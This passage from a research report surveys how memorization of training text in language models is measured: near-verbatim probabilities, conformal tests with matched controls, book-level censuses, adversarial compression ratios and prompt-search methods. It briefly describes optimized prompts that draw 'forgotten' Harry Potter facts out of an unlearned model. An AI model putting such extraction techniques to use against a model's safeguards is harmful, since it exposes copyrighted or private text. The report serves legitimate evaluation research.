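| OLMo 2 32B | Wikipedia | 0.61 | 1.61 | 2.57 |
| Pythia 12B | Enron emails | 3.84 | 6.52 | 7.80 |
| Llama 2 70B | *Orlando* | 0.11 | 0.31 | about 0.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | *Winnie-the-Pooh* | 3.75 | 10.86 | 15.64 |
| Llama 2 70B | *The Great Gatsby* | 7.24 | 20.91 | 32.3 |

Cooper and colleagues compare the 2.57% for OLMo with 1.42%, the beam search result at a tolerance of zero. Exact scoring finds 1.61%, so the gain from counting near-copies is somewhat smaller than their comparison suggests, though still large.

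Many of the additional passages are far above the threshold. For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* pass only when near-copies count. Their average near-verbatim probability is 8.6%, and 1,289 of them have a verbatim probability of zero. The near-copies often differ from the original text only in trivial ways, such as a space after a dash.

No fixed multiplier can convert an exact probability into a near-verbatim one. For the median extracted passage, the exact wording accounts for 62% of the near-verbatim probability in Pythia 12B on emails, 28% in Llama 2 7B on *The Great Gatsby*, and 0.03% in OLMo 2 7B on Wikipedia. This share rises with model size for Pythia on emails but falls for Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*. Cooper and colleagues suggest that Llama may have trained on several editions of the novel, but they did not test this.

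### Why a 0.1% passage can appear on the first attempt

Cooper and colleagues found that one deterministic attempt can often produce a near-copy of a passage whose probability of being reproduced exactly is only 0.1%, which simple arithmetic can explain.

Suppose a passage has 47 tokens to which the model assigns 100% probability and three punctuation marks to which it assigns 10% each. The probability of an exact copy is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the model assigns 90% to a different mark in each place and then continues with the same words, the version with all three changes has a probability of 72.9%. Greedy decoding produces that version every time.

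The low probability can also come from many small uncertainties, as when each of the 50 tokens has a probability of about 87%. Each is still the most likely token at its position, so greedy decoding reproduces the passage exactly.

Punctuation also makes a large difference for a sentence by Joseph Addison that Virginia Woolf quotes in *Orlando*. Llama 2 70B gives the exact text a probability of 0.075%, but it gives 23.2%, about 300 times as much, to a version that differs mainly in punctuation. The near-copies together have a probability of at least 40.8%.

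Deterministic decoding does not always work. A passage may have a probability of only 0.1% because, at a single word, the model gives a much higher probability to an entirely different continuation. Greedy decoding then follows that continuation and produces no copy. We cannot distinguish this case from the others by the exact probability alone, but we often can with the beam search.

In a copyright case, a low probability of producing an exact copy is therefore weak evidence that someone would need thousands of prompts to reproduce the work, at least if they have the model's weights and can choose the decoding rule.

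### Choosing a tolerance

The right tolerance depends on the text, because edit distance treats all tokens alike. In a passage about the Academy Awards, OLMo 2 13B wrote "Award Committee" where the original had "Executive Committee". Edit distance counts this as one change, the same as a different comma. Neither change matters much in a novel, but one wrong digit makes a copied phone number useless, so the tolerance should be zero for the digits even if the surrounding words may vary.

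A strict tolerance misses real copies when formatting differs. Cooper and colleagues compared their edit-distance rule on *Winnie-the-Pooh* with BLEU, a machine-translation score that measures how many short runs of words two texts share. With Llama 2 70B, 889 passages passed both tests. Another 123 passed only the BLEU test, mostly because line breaks or punctuation pushed the edit distance above 5. Six passed only the edit-distance test, mainly because small changes to A. A. Milne's invented words broke up the shared runs. The researchers read the passages that passed only one test and found that all were nearly identical to the original.

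A loose rule can count text that is not a near-copy, and the length of the match matters as much as the number of changes. Five changes in 50 tokens leave 90% of the passage intact, but five changes in 10 tokens could leave very little. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, as the usual minimum for claiming extraction.

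That criticism targets *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reports that fine-tuned models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Its measure collects every run of at least five consecutive words that an output shares with the book, after removing some overlaps with the prompt, and pools these runs over 100 outputs for each excerpt. A book of 300 excerpts would yield 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book. If a phrase such as "two cups on the table" appears in just one output, it counts as covered everywhere it occurs in the book.

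With that much text, some five-word matches will be coincidences. Cooper points out that the paper includes no negative controls, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is due to coincidence. The criticism does not apply to the paper's longest matches, of hundreds of consecutive words, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction.

The tolerance of 5 in 50 tokens was more reliable. Cooper and colleagues applied it to 10,457 passages from a book published in 2025 and to 2,000 emails outside the training data, and found no matches. Among 5,000 passages from newer Wikipedia pages, they found five matches across the three OLMo models, and traced all five to wording that was already online before the models' training cutoff.

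Even a valid near-verbatim match supports a slightly weaker claim than an exact one. As Cooper and colleagues explain in their work on matched comparisons, it indicates that the training data contained text that matches the target within the allowed tolerance, but it does not show that the model memorized that exact version.

### Why a lower bound cannot prove absence

A lower bound of 5% means the model will produce a near-copy at least 5% of the time under the stated conditions. A bound of zero is inconclusive, because the beam search may have dropped every near-copy along the way. With OLMo 2 32B, the basic search missed 19 of the 161 Wikipedia passages that exact scoring had identified. Doubling the beam width to 40 helps only a little. On *Winnie-the-Pooh* with Llama 2 70B, it raised extracted passages from 962 to 988 and nearly doubled the running time.

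The search for near-copies misses more as the probabilities get smaller. When Cooper and colleagues counted near-copies as well as exact copies of passages from *The Da Vinci Code* produced by Llama 3.1 70B, the share of the book within reach of 100,000 attempts rose from 12.3% to 18.7%. But at the far lower probabilities that still indicate memorization, the measured near-verbatim share was 51.5%, against 68.5% for exact copies. Every exact copy also counts as a near-copy, so the search must have missed some, and the true near-verbatim share is at least 68.5%.

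Exact scoring takes little enough compute to run alongside the beam search. The exact probability is also a lower bound on the near-verbatim probability, so an evaluator can use whichever result is higher.

Ruling out a near-copy requires an upper bound on its probability. The refined search provides one by adding up the probability of every partial text it dropped for lack of room while a near-copy was still possible. If that total and the lower bound were both tiny, a near-copy would be very unlikely for that prefix and decoding rule. Cooper and colleagues found that the upper bound was often too loose to be useful.

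## Telling memorization from predictable text

A high generation probability shows that a model readily produces a passage, but not why. The model may have memorized the passage, it may be copying words from the prompt, or the text may be so predictable that any good model would continue it the same way.

Evaluators use negative controls to rule out these other explanations. They run the same test on text the model cannot have memorized, usually because it is newer than the model's training data. If this unseen text scores as high as the training text, the result is not evidence of memorization.

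### Success without memorization

In a deliberately extreme example, the "repeat after me" experiment by Cooper and colleagues, a chat model repeated unseen passages as often as training passages. An evaluator who had tested only the training passages might have reported extracting 70% of them.

Carlini and other researchers noticed this loophole in 2021, in the first study of extraction from large language models, and avoided it by using only short prompts. They still got many false positives from text that is easy to continue, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or "I love you" repeated over and over.

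More serious methods can fail in the same way. In 2024, Avi Schwarzschild and other researchers proposed counting a text as memorized if a computer search can find a prompt shorter than the text that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues applied a slightly modified version to Llama 2 13B. They found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. Llama 2 may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but finding a shorter prompt does not establish that.

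The Brunson prompt contained several words of the remark, which may have helped the model produce it. Cooper sees a similar risk that the prompts in the fine-tuning study *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* leaked wording.

Schwarzschild's group ran negative controls on random strings and recent news articles and found no false positives. But they ran these controls on Pythia models, while their main results came from Llama 2 and Phi-1.5. Random strings and news articles also didn't resemble the famous quotations in those results. A control is much more informative if it uses the same model, procedure and kind of text as the main test, which Cooper and colleagues call a matched comparison.

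### How the conformal test works

A matched comparison still leaves open how far above the controls a passage must score. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues answer this with a conformal test, which uses only the order of the scores. It works like this:

1. Fix the model, the decoding rule, the prompts and the scoring method. Also choose α, the highest acceptable false-positive rate, which is the chance of wrongly claiming that the model memorized an unseen passage. Do all this before looking at any scores.
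2. Collect N controls, selected in the same way as the passages under test (the candidates) and with the same source, format and length. If the candidates are Wikipedia entries from before the end of training, the controls can be entries from afterwards.
3. Score every candidate and every control. The score is usually the generation probability.
4. Compute a p-value for each candidate:

   p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) ÷ (N + 1)

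5. Claim memorization if p is at most α. Otherwise, make no claim.

The last two steps are equivalent to setting a threshold. The candidate must score strictly higher than the control with the Kth highest score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down to a whole number.

Suppose the five highest scores among 99 controls are 2%, 0.4%, 0.09%, 0.03% and 0.01%. With α at 5%, K is 5, so a candidate must score above 0.01%. With α at 1%, K is 1, so it must score above 2%.

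| Candidate's score | Controls at or above it | p-value | Claim at α = 5%? | Claim at α = 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5 | 6% | No | No |
| 0.05% | 3 | 4% | Yes | No |
| 3% | 0 | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| 99% | 0 | 1% | Yes | Yes |

The false-positive guarantee depends on an assumption called exchangeability. If the candidate is an unseen passage, and the evaluator selected it in the same way as the 99 controls, then nothing distinguishes its score from theirs. It is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it lands in the top five 5% of the time. With N controls and a cutoff at the top K ranks, the false-positive rate is K ÷ (N + 1), whatever the distribution of scores. Ties count against the candidate, so they can only lower this rate.

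This is also why an evaluator with N controls cannot certify a false-positive rate below 1 ÷ (N + 1). A candidate can rank no higher than first, and with 99 controls, an unseen passage ranks first by chance 1% of the time. If the evaluator then sets α to 0.5%, K rounds down to zero and no candidate can pass. Certifying a rate of 0.1% takes at least 999 controls.

The exposure measure from *The Secret Sharer* uses the same logic. When researchers plant a randomly chosen nine-digit number in the training data, all the other nine-digit numbers serve as nearly perfect controls. The planted number that ranked first out of a billion has a p-value of one in a billion, and exposure is the p-value on a logarithmic scale (−log₂ p).

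The guarantee holds on average over the sets of controls an evaluator might have drawn. Cooper and colleagues calculate that with 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true false-positive rate exceeds the certified one for 44% of possible sets. The excess is usually small, and the true rate is at most 0.18% for 95% of sets.

The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so an evaluator who tests 5,000 unseen passages at a false-positive rate of 0.1% should expect about five false claims. Keeping the chance of any false claim to 5% would take about 100,000 controls with the simplest correction. The less demanding Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of claims that are false.

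### Ten tokens against fifty

Cooper and colleagues tried the test on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The candidates were passages from 5,000 Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends. The controls came from 5,000 entries dated 2024. Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a suffix of 10 or 50 tokens, and the model had to reproduce the suffix exactly under greedy decoding.

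| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The floor is the false-positive rate that can be established from the controls. For 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 91 of the 5,000 controls, and adding one to both numbers, as in the p-value formula, gives 1.84%. That is about 24% of the 7.54% rate for training passages. A study that tested only training passages would have attributed all of the 7.54% to memorization.

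A 10-token match is weak evidence of memorization because the model often completes unseen text just as well, but the comparison does not identify which matches are false. For 50-token suffixes, the 0.04% floor comes from a single reproduced control. That control turned out to contain text from before 2024, so even this floor is too high.

The threshold for memorization can be made stricter with generation probabilities, but not with a greedy test. With top-k sampling (k = 40) and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needs a probability above 95% to count as memorized, while a 50-token suffix needs only about 0.0009%. The longer suffix has a lower threshold because unseen text often has a high probability across 10 tokens but almost never across 50.

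To compare the two lengths fairly, Cooper and colleagues subtract the certified false-positive rate from the share of training passages above the threshold:

calibrated memorization rate = share of training passages above the threshold − false-positive rate

This comes to 1.06% for 10-token suffixes and 2.64% for 50-token suffixes, so the longer suffixes show more memorization, even though the model reproduces far fewer of them.

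Cooper and colleagues used a fixed cutoff of 0.1% for 50-token suffixes in their earlier book study. That is more than 100 times stricter than necessary at that length, judging by the Wikipedia controls, but it would be much too lenient for 10-token suffixes.

If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold is too low and some claims of memorization will be false. Training text among the controls can make the threshold too high, which causes the test to miss real memorization. Cooper and colleagues found older text in 12 of their 5,000 controls. Removing those 12 raised the calibrated rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting, where the threshold is the highest control score.

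Matched controls also allow comparisons between models of different sizes. Larger models predict all text better, so a larger model could reproduce more training passages without having memorized more. Setting each model's threshold from its own scores on the controls corrects for this. At a 1% false-positive rate under full sampling, the calibrated rates were 7.62%, 9.08% and 11.38% for OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. This increase is evidence that the larger models memorized more.

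### Four books and their later counterparts

In a copyright case, the question is usually how much of one particular book a model has memorized. The conformal test does not fit this question, because nobody is drawing a random sample from a population. Cooper and colleagues instead score every overlapping window of the book and compare the results with those for a newer book by the same author.

They did this for four pairs of books with Llama 3.1 70B. The older book in each pair was in the model's training data, and the newer one came out after the data's December 2023 cutoff. In two of the pairs, both books are from the same series. The threshold is the highest score of any 50-token suffix in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

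A new book can quote old text that the model may have memorized. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Because the highest score sets the threshold, a single famous quotation could push the threshold close to 1 and hide nearly all the memorization in the older book. Cooper and colleagues had the AI model Claude search the web for the source of each high-scoring passage. They removed a passage only after a person had verified its source, and they removed nothing from the older books.

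| Book in training data | Newer control book | Threshold | Coverage above the threshold | Coverage at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | None |

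The thresholds are so small because each is the product of 50 token probabilities. A probability of 10⁻²¹ means an average of about 38% per token, and 10⁻²⁷ means about 29%. The model did no better than this on any passage of the authors' new prose.

The method does not find memorization in every training book. In *Killer Instinct*, a Joseph Finder thriller that was in the training data, only one window scored above the threshold, and the book's scores overall look just like those of Finder's newer novel.

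The census gives no false-positive rate, and each threshold depends on one control book. Another new novel by Dan Brown might contain a more predictable passage than any in *The Secret of Secrets*. The thresholds also depend on which passages were removed, since wrongly discarding a high-scoring one would set the threshold too low and make memorization look more extensive. Both concerns are limited, though, because most of the coverage remains even with thresholds 100,000 times higher, as the last column of the table shows.

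In the earlier book study, Cooper and colleagues did not count suffixes with probabilities close to zero, and suggested thinking of them as the work of "a monkey at the typewriter". The census gives a reason to drop that comparison. A language model that has not memorized a passage still writes fluent prose rather than hitting keys at random. A probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is too low for anyone to obtain the passage by sampling, but it is 100,000 times the highest probability the model gave to any passage in Dan Brown's new novel.

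### Memorized but out of reach

A model can therefore have memorized a passage that nobody will ever see it produce. This is why Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable memorization only if it scores above the threshold from a matched comparison and the procedure is nearly certain (95%, for example) to produce it within the query budget.

A passage can meet either condition without the other. A model may produce a ten-token stock phrase on almost every attempt, but the phrase still doesn't count as memorized if the model completes unseen phrases just as easily.

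*The Da Vinci Code* shows the opposite case on a large scale. The model has memorized 68.5% of the book, but suffixes with at least a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts cover only 12.3% of it. Each of those suffixes has a probability of at least 0.003%.

The size of this gap depends on the procedure. The second condition also allows methods other than random sampling, if they use comparable compute. Cooper and colleagues' beam search recovered 10.4% of the same book verbatim, including some text that random sampling would be unlikely to produce within 100,000 attempts.

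### Models that complete text they never saw

Some researchers argue that reproducing a text is poor evidence of memorization, because models can complete text that was not in their training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by deleting text from the training data and training new models from scratch.

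They first trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and found 151,598 passages whose last 25 tokens it could produce exactly when given the first 25. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages and trained new models of several sizes on what remained. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. When the filter instead removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%.

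To find out why, Liu and colleagues took a random selection of the passages that the new model could still complete and searched the original training data for similar text. They found near-duplicates every time. Under the stricter filters, more of the passages that the model could still complete were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had creatively come up with the same words.

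*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the setup with a smaller OLMo 2 model. Many of the memorized texts it found were software licenses and other boilerplate, which tend to circulate in many slightly different versions, so deleting one exact version leaves the others in the data.

Liu and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately. They took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen and fine-tuned the models on up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each. In one version, random tokens replaced about half of the original ones. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could then complete the original text word for word. No single copy contained the whole text, but together the copies contained the information in it. The experiment is therefore a strong objection to defining "seen in training" by shared runs of words, and Liu and colleagues mainly use it that way.

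Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model that correctly answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" may have memorized the answer or calculated it, and the output alone does not show which. They propose measuring memorization by compression instead. A model has memorized a text to the extent that the text can be stored in fewer bits using that model than using a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the language.

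Morris and colleagues also trained models on deduplicated web text cut into 64-token sequences. With very small training sets, the models could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the training sets grew, the success rate fell until it almost exactly matched the rate on unseen text. Morris and colleagues conclude that, with a large enough training set free of duplicates, general predictability explains all successful extraction.

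Cooper and colleagues reply that neither study removed near-duplicates of training text from the sequences it treated as unseen. A model that completes such a sequence may have memorized the near-duplicate in its training data. They found the same problem in their own controls, where apparent false positives turned out to be older text.

The reply works well against the deletion experiment, since Liu and colleagues themselves found the near-duplicates. It is weaker against Morris and colleagues, who describe their deduplication as perfect. The step they describe targets sequences that become identical when cut to 64 tokens, so near-copies may have remained. However, Cooper and colleagues do not show that near-copies explain the result.

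Morris and colleagues tested training text and unseen text in the same way, found equal completion rates, and correctly concluded that these completions were not evidence of memorization. The same kind of comparison would settle the arithmetic example. An evaluator could use other calculations of similar difficulty as controls, and a model that really calculates would do equally well on those.

But a model may still have memorized some text even when the average rates are equal. In the same study, one small model could reproduce an entire Japanese sequence from its first token, although it was one of about 260,000 sequences in a training set without duplicates. Real training data also contains many copies of popular works, and the census found extensive memorization among them.

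The near-duplicate explanation needs evidence in each case. If researchers assumed a hidden near-duplicate whenever a model completed an unseen text, no result could count against their method. They can check for near-duplicates when the training data is public, as it is for OLMo. For models with undisclosed data, they can only search for earlier versions of the text elsewhere.

### When no good control exists

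Some texts have no close match. Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another Sherlock Holmes story, so nobody can compare the existing ones with a new one that the model has not seen. Cooper and colleagues suggest looser controls, such as other mysteries from after training ended or a wide range of recent English prose.

The evaluator can then claim only that the passage is much more predictable to the model than recent mysteries are, and part of the difference may come from Doyle's style or the age of the language. An evaluator can compensate by requiring a higher score. In the book census, Cooper and colleagues also applied the strictest of their four thresholds, 10⁻²¹, to every book. Evaluators should report how they chose the controls and whether they checked them for older text, because readers cannot interpret a threshold without that information.

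An evaluator can also vary the model instead of the text, by training several reference models without the passage and checking whether the model under test gives the passage a higher probability than they do. This avoids the need for similar passages, but it requires training many models in nearly the same way as the original, which few people could afford for a large model. Ranking also has the same limit as before, so with 256 reference models it cannot support a false-positive rate much below 0.4%. Using this approach in 2022, Carlini and other researchers reached lower rates by fitting a bell curve to the scores, which makes the result depend on how well the curve fits.

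Some safety questions do not require a control. A developer who only wants to know how likely a model is to output a particular set of dangerous instructions does not need one, because the risk is the same whether the model memorized the instructions or worked them out.

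## Searching for a prompt that brings the text out

Most of the tests so far prompt the model with the words that come before the target text in the original. An evaluator may not know those words, for example when a private document survives only as an excerpt. With a hazardous text, nobody may know which request would lead a model to produce it. Even when the preceding words are known, prompting with them can fail, as it often does with chat models. In these cases, the evaluator has to search for a prompt that works.

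Searching makes a success harder to interpret. The evaluator keeps a prompt because it produces the target text, so the prompt may contain some or all of the information in that text. A request to repeat a quoted passage obviously does, but an optimized prompt can also encode that information without containing any readable phrases.

### What the searches optimize

Every search needs a set of permitted prompts and a way to score them, usually by how likely the model is to generate the target text when given the prompt. The methods differ in how they look for high-scoring prompts and in how much access to the model they need.

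| Search | What it looks for | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Varied natural prompts | A success among prompts that people wrote in advance | Outputs |
| Random token search | Tokens that make the target text more probable | Token probabilities |
| Gradient-guided token search | The same | Weights |
| Vector optimization | Numerical inputs that make the target text more probable | Weights and direct control of the input |
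| Investigator models | Many realistic prompts that lead to the output | Outputs, over many runs |

Results from natural prompts are the easiest to interpret. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model to forget *Harry Potter*, and its answers to English questions suggested that they had succeeded. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues asked the same questions in Russian and got correct answers. The questions did not contain the answers, so the information must have come from the model.

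Gradient-guided search starts from random tokens. The gradient shows roughly how putting a different token at each position would change the target text's probability. The search uses it to shortlist replacements, tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting prompts usually look like gibberish. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that random search, which tests replacements without a gradient, performed slightly worse but gave the same overall pattern of results.

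A search can also optimize for something other than the target text. In another test of the *Harry Potter* model, Schwarzschild and colleagues optimized prompts only to make the model begin its reply cooperatively. These prompts drew out 57% of the correct responses before the attempted forgetting and 50% afterwards. The search program never had the correct answers, so it could not have hidden them in the prompts.

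### The adversarial compression ratio

When the search does use the target text, the evaluator needs some way to limit how much of it the prompt can supply. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed a limit on length. Their adversarial compression ratio is

ratio = (tokens in the target text) ÷ (tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it)

One test looks for the shortest prompt that makes the model produce the text exactly under greedy decoding. The text counts as memorized if it is longer than that prompt. The reasoning is that the model's weights must have supplied whatever the prompt did not.

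Nobody can check every possible prompt, so the program searches for a short one by trial and error. It starts with prompts of five tokens. If it finds one that produces the text, it tries one token fewer. If it doesn't, it tries five more tokens and allows more search steps. The shortest prompt it finds may not be the shortest that exists, so the measured ratio is a lower bound on the true one.

The ratio can reveal text that a prefix test misses. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors and then trained it to forget 200 of them. After 16 steps of the second training, the model could no longer complete any of the 200 answers exactly, but the search still found short prompts for a considerable share of them. A developer who relied on the prefix test would have stopped the training too early. We can't tell how many of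 the short prompts the search could have found if the model had not memorized the answers, because the controls used other models.

The results for famous quotations raise the same doubt. With Pythia 1.4B, 47 of 100 quotations passed the test, meaning they had a ratio above 1. None of the controls, which were random strings and news sentences, passed. But when Schwarzschild and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the 100 quotations, 11 of the paraphrases passed.

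They cite the drop from 47 to 11 as evidence that the test detects exact wording. The paraphrases are also a better control than news sentences because they resemble the quotations much more closely. If the model had seen none of the paraphrases, the false-positive floor would be (11 + 1) ÷ (100 + 1), or about 12%, a quarter of the rate for the real quotations. The true floor could be lower, because some paraphrases may have passed by closely matching a memorized original.

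### A quotation from after the training cutoff

The clearest counterexample is a 2026 remark by Jalen Brunson, which Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to produce with a 22-token prompt. The remark is 23 tokens long, so the ratio of text length to prompt length is 1.05, compared with 1.21 for the Gretzky line.

Cooper and colleagues modified the original rule for success. The published program stops as soon as teacher forcing ranks the correct token first at every position. The correct token's lead is often so small that tiny numerical differences can reverse the order when the model generates text. In 11 of their 16 runs, a prompt the program had marked as successful did not produce the target text. They don't know whether this affected the published results.

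They therefore required an average probability of at least 90% per token (geometric mean). That guarantees a probability of at least 0.9²³, or about 9%, for the whole Brunson remark under full sampling. This is easily enough to obtain the remark in practice, but it is a weaker requirement than producing the text every time under greedy decoding. The counterexample is also a single case with a margin of one token, but it shows that a prompt shorter than the text does not prove memorization under this rule.

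Like the Brunson prompt, the four-token prompt that Schwarzschild and colleagues use to illustrate their method reuses words from its target text. The target is Hamlet's "To be or not to be", and the prompt includes the opening words of the line. Cooper and colleagues suggest counting reused tokens as extra prompt length, though they have not tested this. If each reused token added one to the length, a single reused token would lower the Brunson ratio to 1, and the prompt would no longer pass.

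Such a penalty would not catch a prompt that conveys the text in other words, such as a translation or a set of synonyms. More fundamentally, the ratio compares token counts, but a prompt's ability to specify a text depends on how much information it contains.

Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces one output. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 32,000 times as many 23-token texts as there are shorter prompts. At most about one in 32,000 of those texts can therefore have a ratio above 1, meaning that a prompt shorter than the text produces it. This makes the ratio a strict test for random strings, but it also makes random strings a poor control, because nearly all of them would fail whatever the search did.

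Ordinary sentences take much less information to specify than random strings. Choosing one token out of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so a 22-token prompt can carry up to 329 bits. If a model with no prompt gives each token of an ordinary sentence a probability of 10%, specifying 23 such tokens takes only about 76 bits, less than a quarter of what the prompt can carry. Search programs probably use this capacity inefficiently, which may be why none of the news sentences passed. A better search program could produce more false positives without any change to the model.

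### One vector that holds 1,568 tokens

Vector optimization shows how much text an input can carry. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, before processing it. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) replaced the prompt with one vector and freely adjusted its numbers, without changing the model's weights, until the model predicted a chosen text.

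A length counted as achievable if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly under teacher forcing. The table gives the longest text, in tokens, that one vector could bring out.

| Model | Old books | New fan fiction | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 160 | 192 | 139 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 |

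The old books came from Project Gutenberg and were part of Pythia's training data. The fan fiction appeared online after October 2024, too late for any of these models to have trained on it. The models did no better on the books than on the fan fiction, so a success with this method does not show whether a model was trained on the text.

The limit on how much text one vector can bring out depends on how unpredictable the text is. Kuratov and colleagues measured this as the number of bits the model needs to encode the text without the vector. For Llama 3.1 8B, one vector could remove about 4,500 to 4,900 bits of uncertainty, whatever the kind of text. Random words reach that limit sooner than prose because each word is harder to predict. An ordinary token from this model's vocabulary can carry at most 17 bits, less than 1/200 of what the vector can.

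More vectors hold more text. With 16 vectors, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that 128 vectors would let Llama 3.1 8B reproduce all of *The Hobbit*. Such a result would not prove that the model contained the novel, since most of the novel could be in the vectors.

The same accounting suggests that the number of bits an input must supply to bring out a text is a better measure than prompt length. A heavily memorized text needs fewer bits because it is already predictable to the model. An evaluator could compare this number across texts, but would still need similar unseen texts as controls.

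### Can some prompt produce any text?

The theoretical result by Jiang and Haghtalab, that almost any GPT-style network can produce any output from some numerical input, fits these experiments. The main step of their proof is short. A layer of such a network normalizes its input x, applies a function f, and adds the result back to x:

output = x + f(normalized x)

To get a desired output y from a layer, we need an input x that satisfies x = y − f(normalized x). Normalization bounds the size of f's input, so f's output is bounded too. The right-hand side therefore maps a sufficiently large ball into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any continuous function of this kind leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is the input we need. Repeating this from the last layer back to the first gives an input for the whole network.

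The proof needs several conditions that a person typing a prompt does not meet:

- The input can be any list of numbers. A typed prompt can use only the fixed vectors that belong to tokens in the vocabulary.
- The evaluator reads the output at every position at once. In ordinary generation, the model picks one token at a time, and each choice becomes part of the next input.
- The network normalizes the input before each layer, as most current models do. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that attention, the component that moves information between positions, does not have this property by itself.

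Jiang and Haghtalab also prove only that an input exists, not that anyone can find it. But for typed prompts of limited length, the counting argument shows that most texts longer than the prompt limit have no prompt that produces them under greedy decoding.

To search for a prompt that produces a particular text, a person must already know the text. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that such a search cannot directly reveal private data or dangerous instructions that the searcher does not have. It can reveal them indirectly if the searcher finds a prompt that forces a harmless opening and the model continues with new information. For an evaluator, only that continuation is evidence of what the model knows.

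In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for short prompts that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. They placed each prompt, of up to ten tokens, before the passage. When the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the text, they succeeded at least 97% of the time with each of the three models they tested. With Falcon-7b, they also tried tokens drawn evenly from the whole ranking, from most to least likely, and succeeded 46% of the time. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

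Finding an optimized prompt that brings out a one-word answer is therefore almost worthless as evidence that the model knew the answer. Bhargava and colleagues tested only single tokens, so we can't infer from their results how often a search could control a whole passage. In the 54% of cases where the search failed, a working prompt may still exist.

They also prove a limit for a single attention layer, whose output combines contributions from the fixed passage and the added tokens. If the passage's contribution pulls away from the desired output by more than k × γ, no k added tokens can correct it. Here γ depends on the layer's weights, the passage and the maximum size of the input vectors. A whole model has many layers and other components, so the theorem cannot yet show that no prompt will produce a given text.

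### Investigator models and realistic prompts

An optimized string of gibberish can show that some prompt produces the text, but no ordinary user would type it. An investigator model is a second language model that searches for prompts people might plausibly write. It tries prompts on the model under test and learns from the results. In 2025, Transluce, an AI research organization, developed investigators like this and a lower bound on how often realistic prompts would bring out a given behavior.

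We can derive a bound of this kind from the rate formula at the start of this report. Let r(x) be the probability that a realistic user writes prompt x, and g(x) the probability that the model then produces the target output. The rate in use is the sum of r(x) × g(x) over all prompts. Now let q(x) be the probability that the investigator writes x. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

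log(rate) ≥ average of [log r(x) + log g(x) − log q(x)]

where the average is over prompts that the investigator writes. An investigator scores well if its prompts are realistic, succeed often and vary widely.

Suppose one realistic prompt in 1,000 asks about a certain topic, and the model produces the target text for 10% of such prompts. The true rate is 1 in 10,000. If the investigator writes prompts on that topic in the same proportions as users do, then r(x) is one-thousandth of q(x) for every prompt, and the bound is exactly 1 in 10,000. If the investigator finds only a tenth of the relevant prompts, the bound falls to 1 in 100,000, which is still valid but only a tenth of the true rate.

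An investigator that always writes the same prompt gets credit only for how often users write exactly that prompt, which is usually almost never. Gibberish prompts score even lower. The bound also gives little credit to prompts that contain the target text, since r(x) is tiny unless users paste that text into their prompts. If they do, the resulting copies are part of the rate in use, but they are not evidence of memorization.

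The bound depends on how a realistic prompt is defined. Evaluators usually have to take r(x) from another language model that imitates users, so the bound applies to real users only to the extent that the imitation is accurate. The average is also estimated from a finite number of prompts, so a reported bound should include its sampling error.

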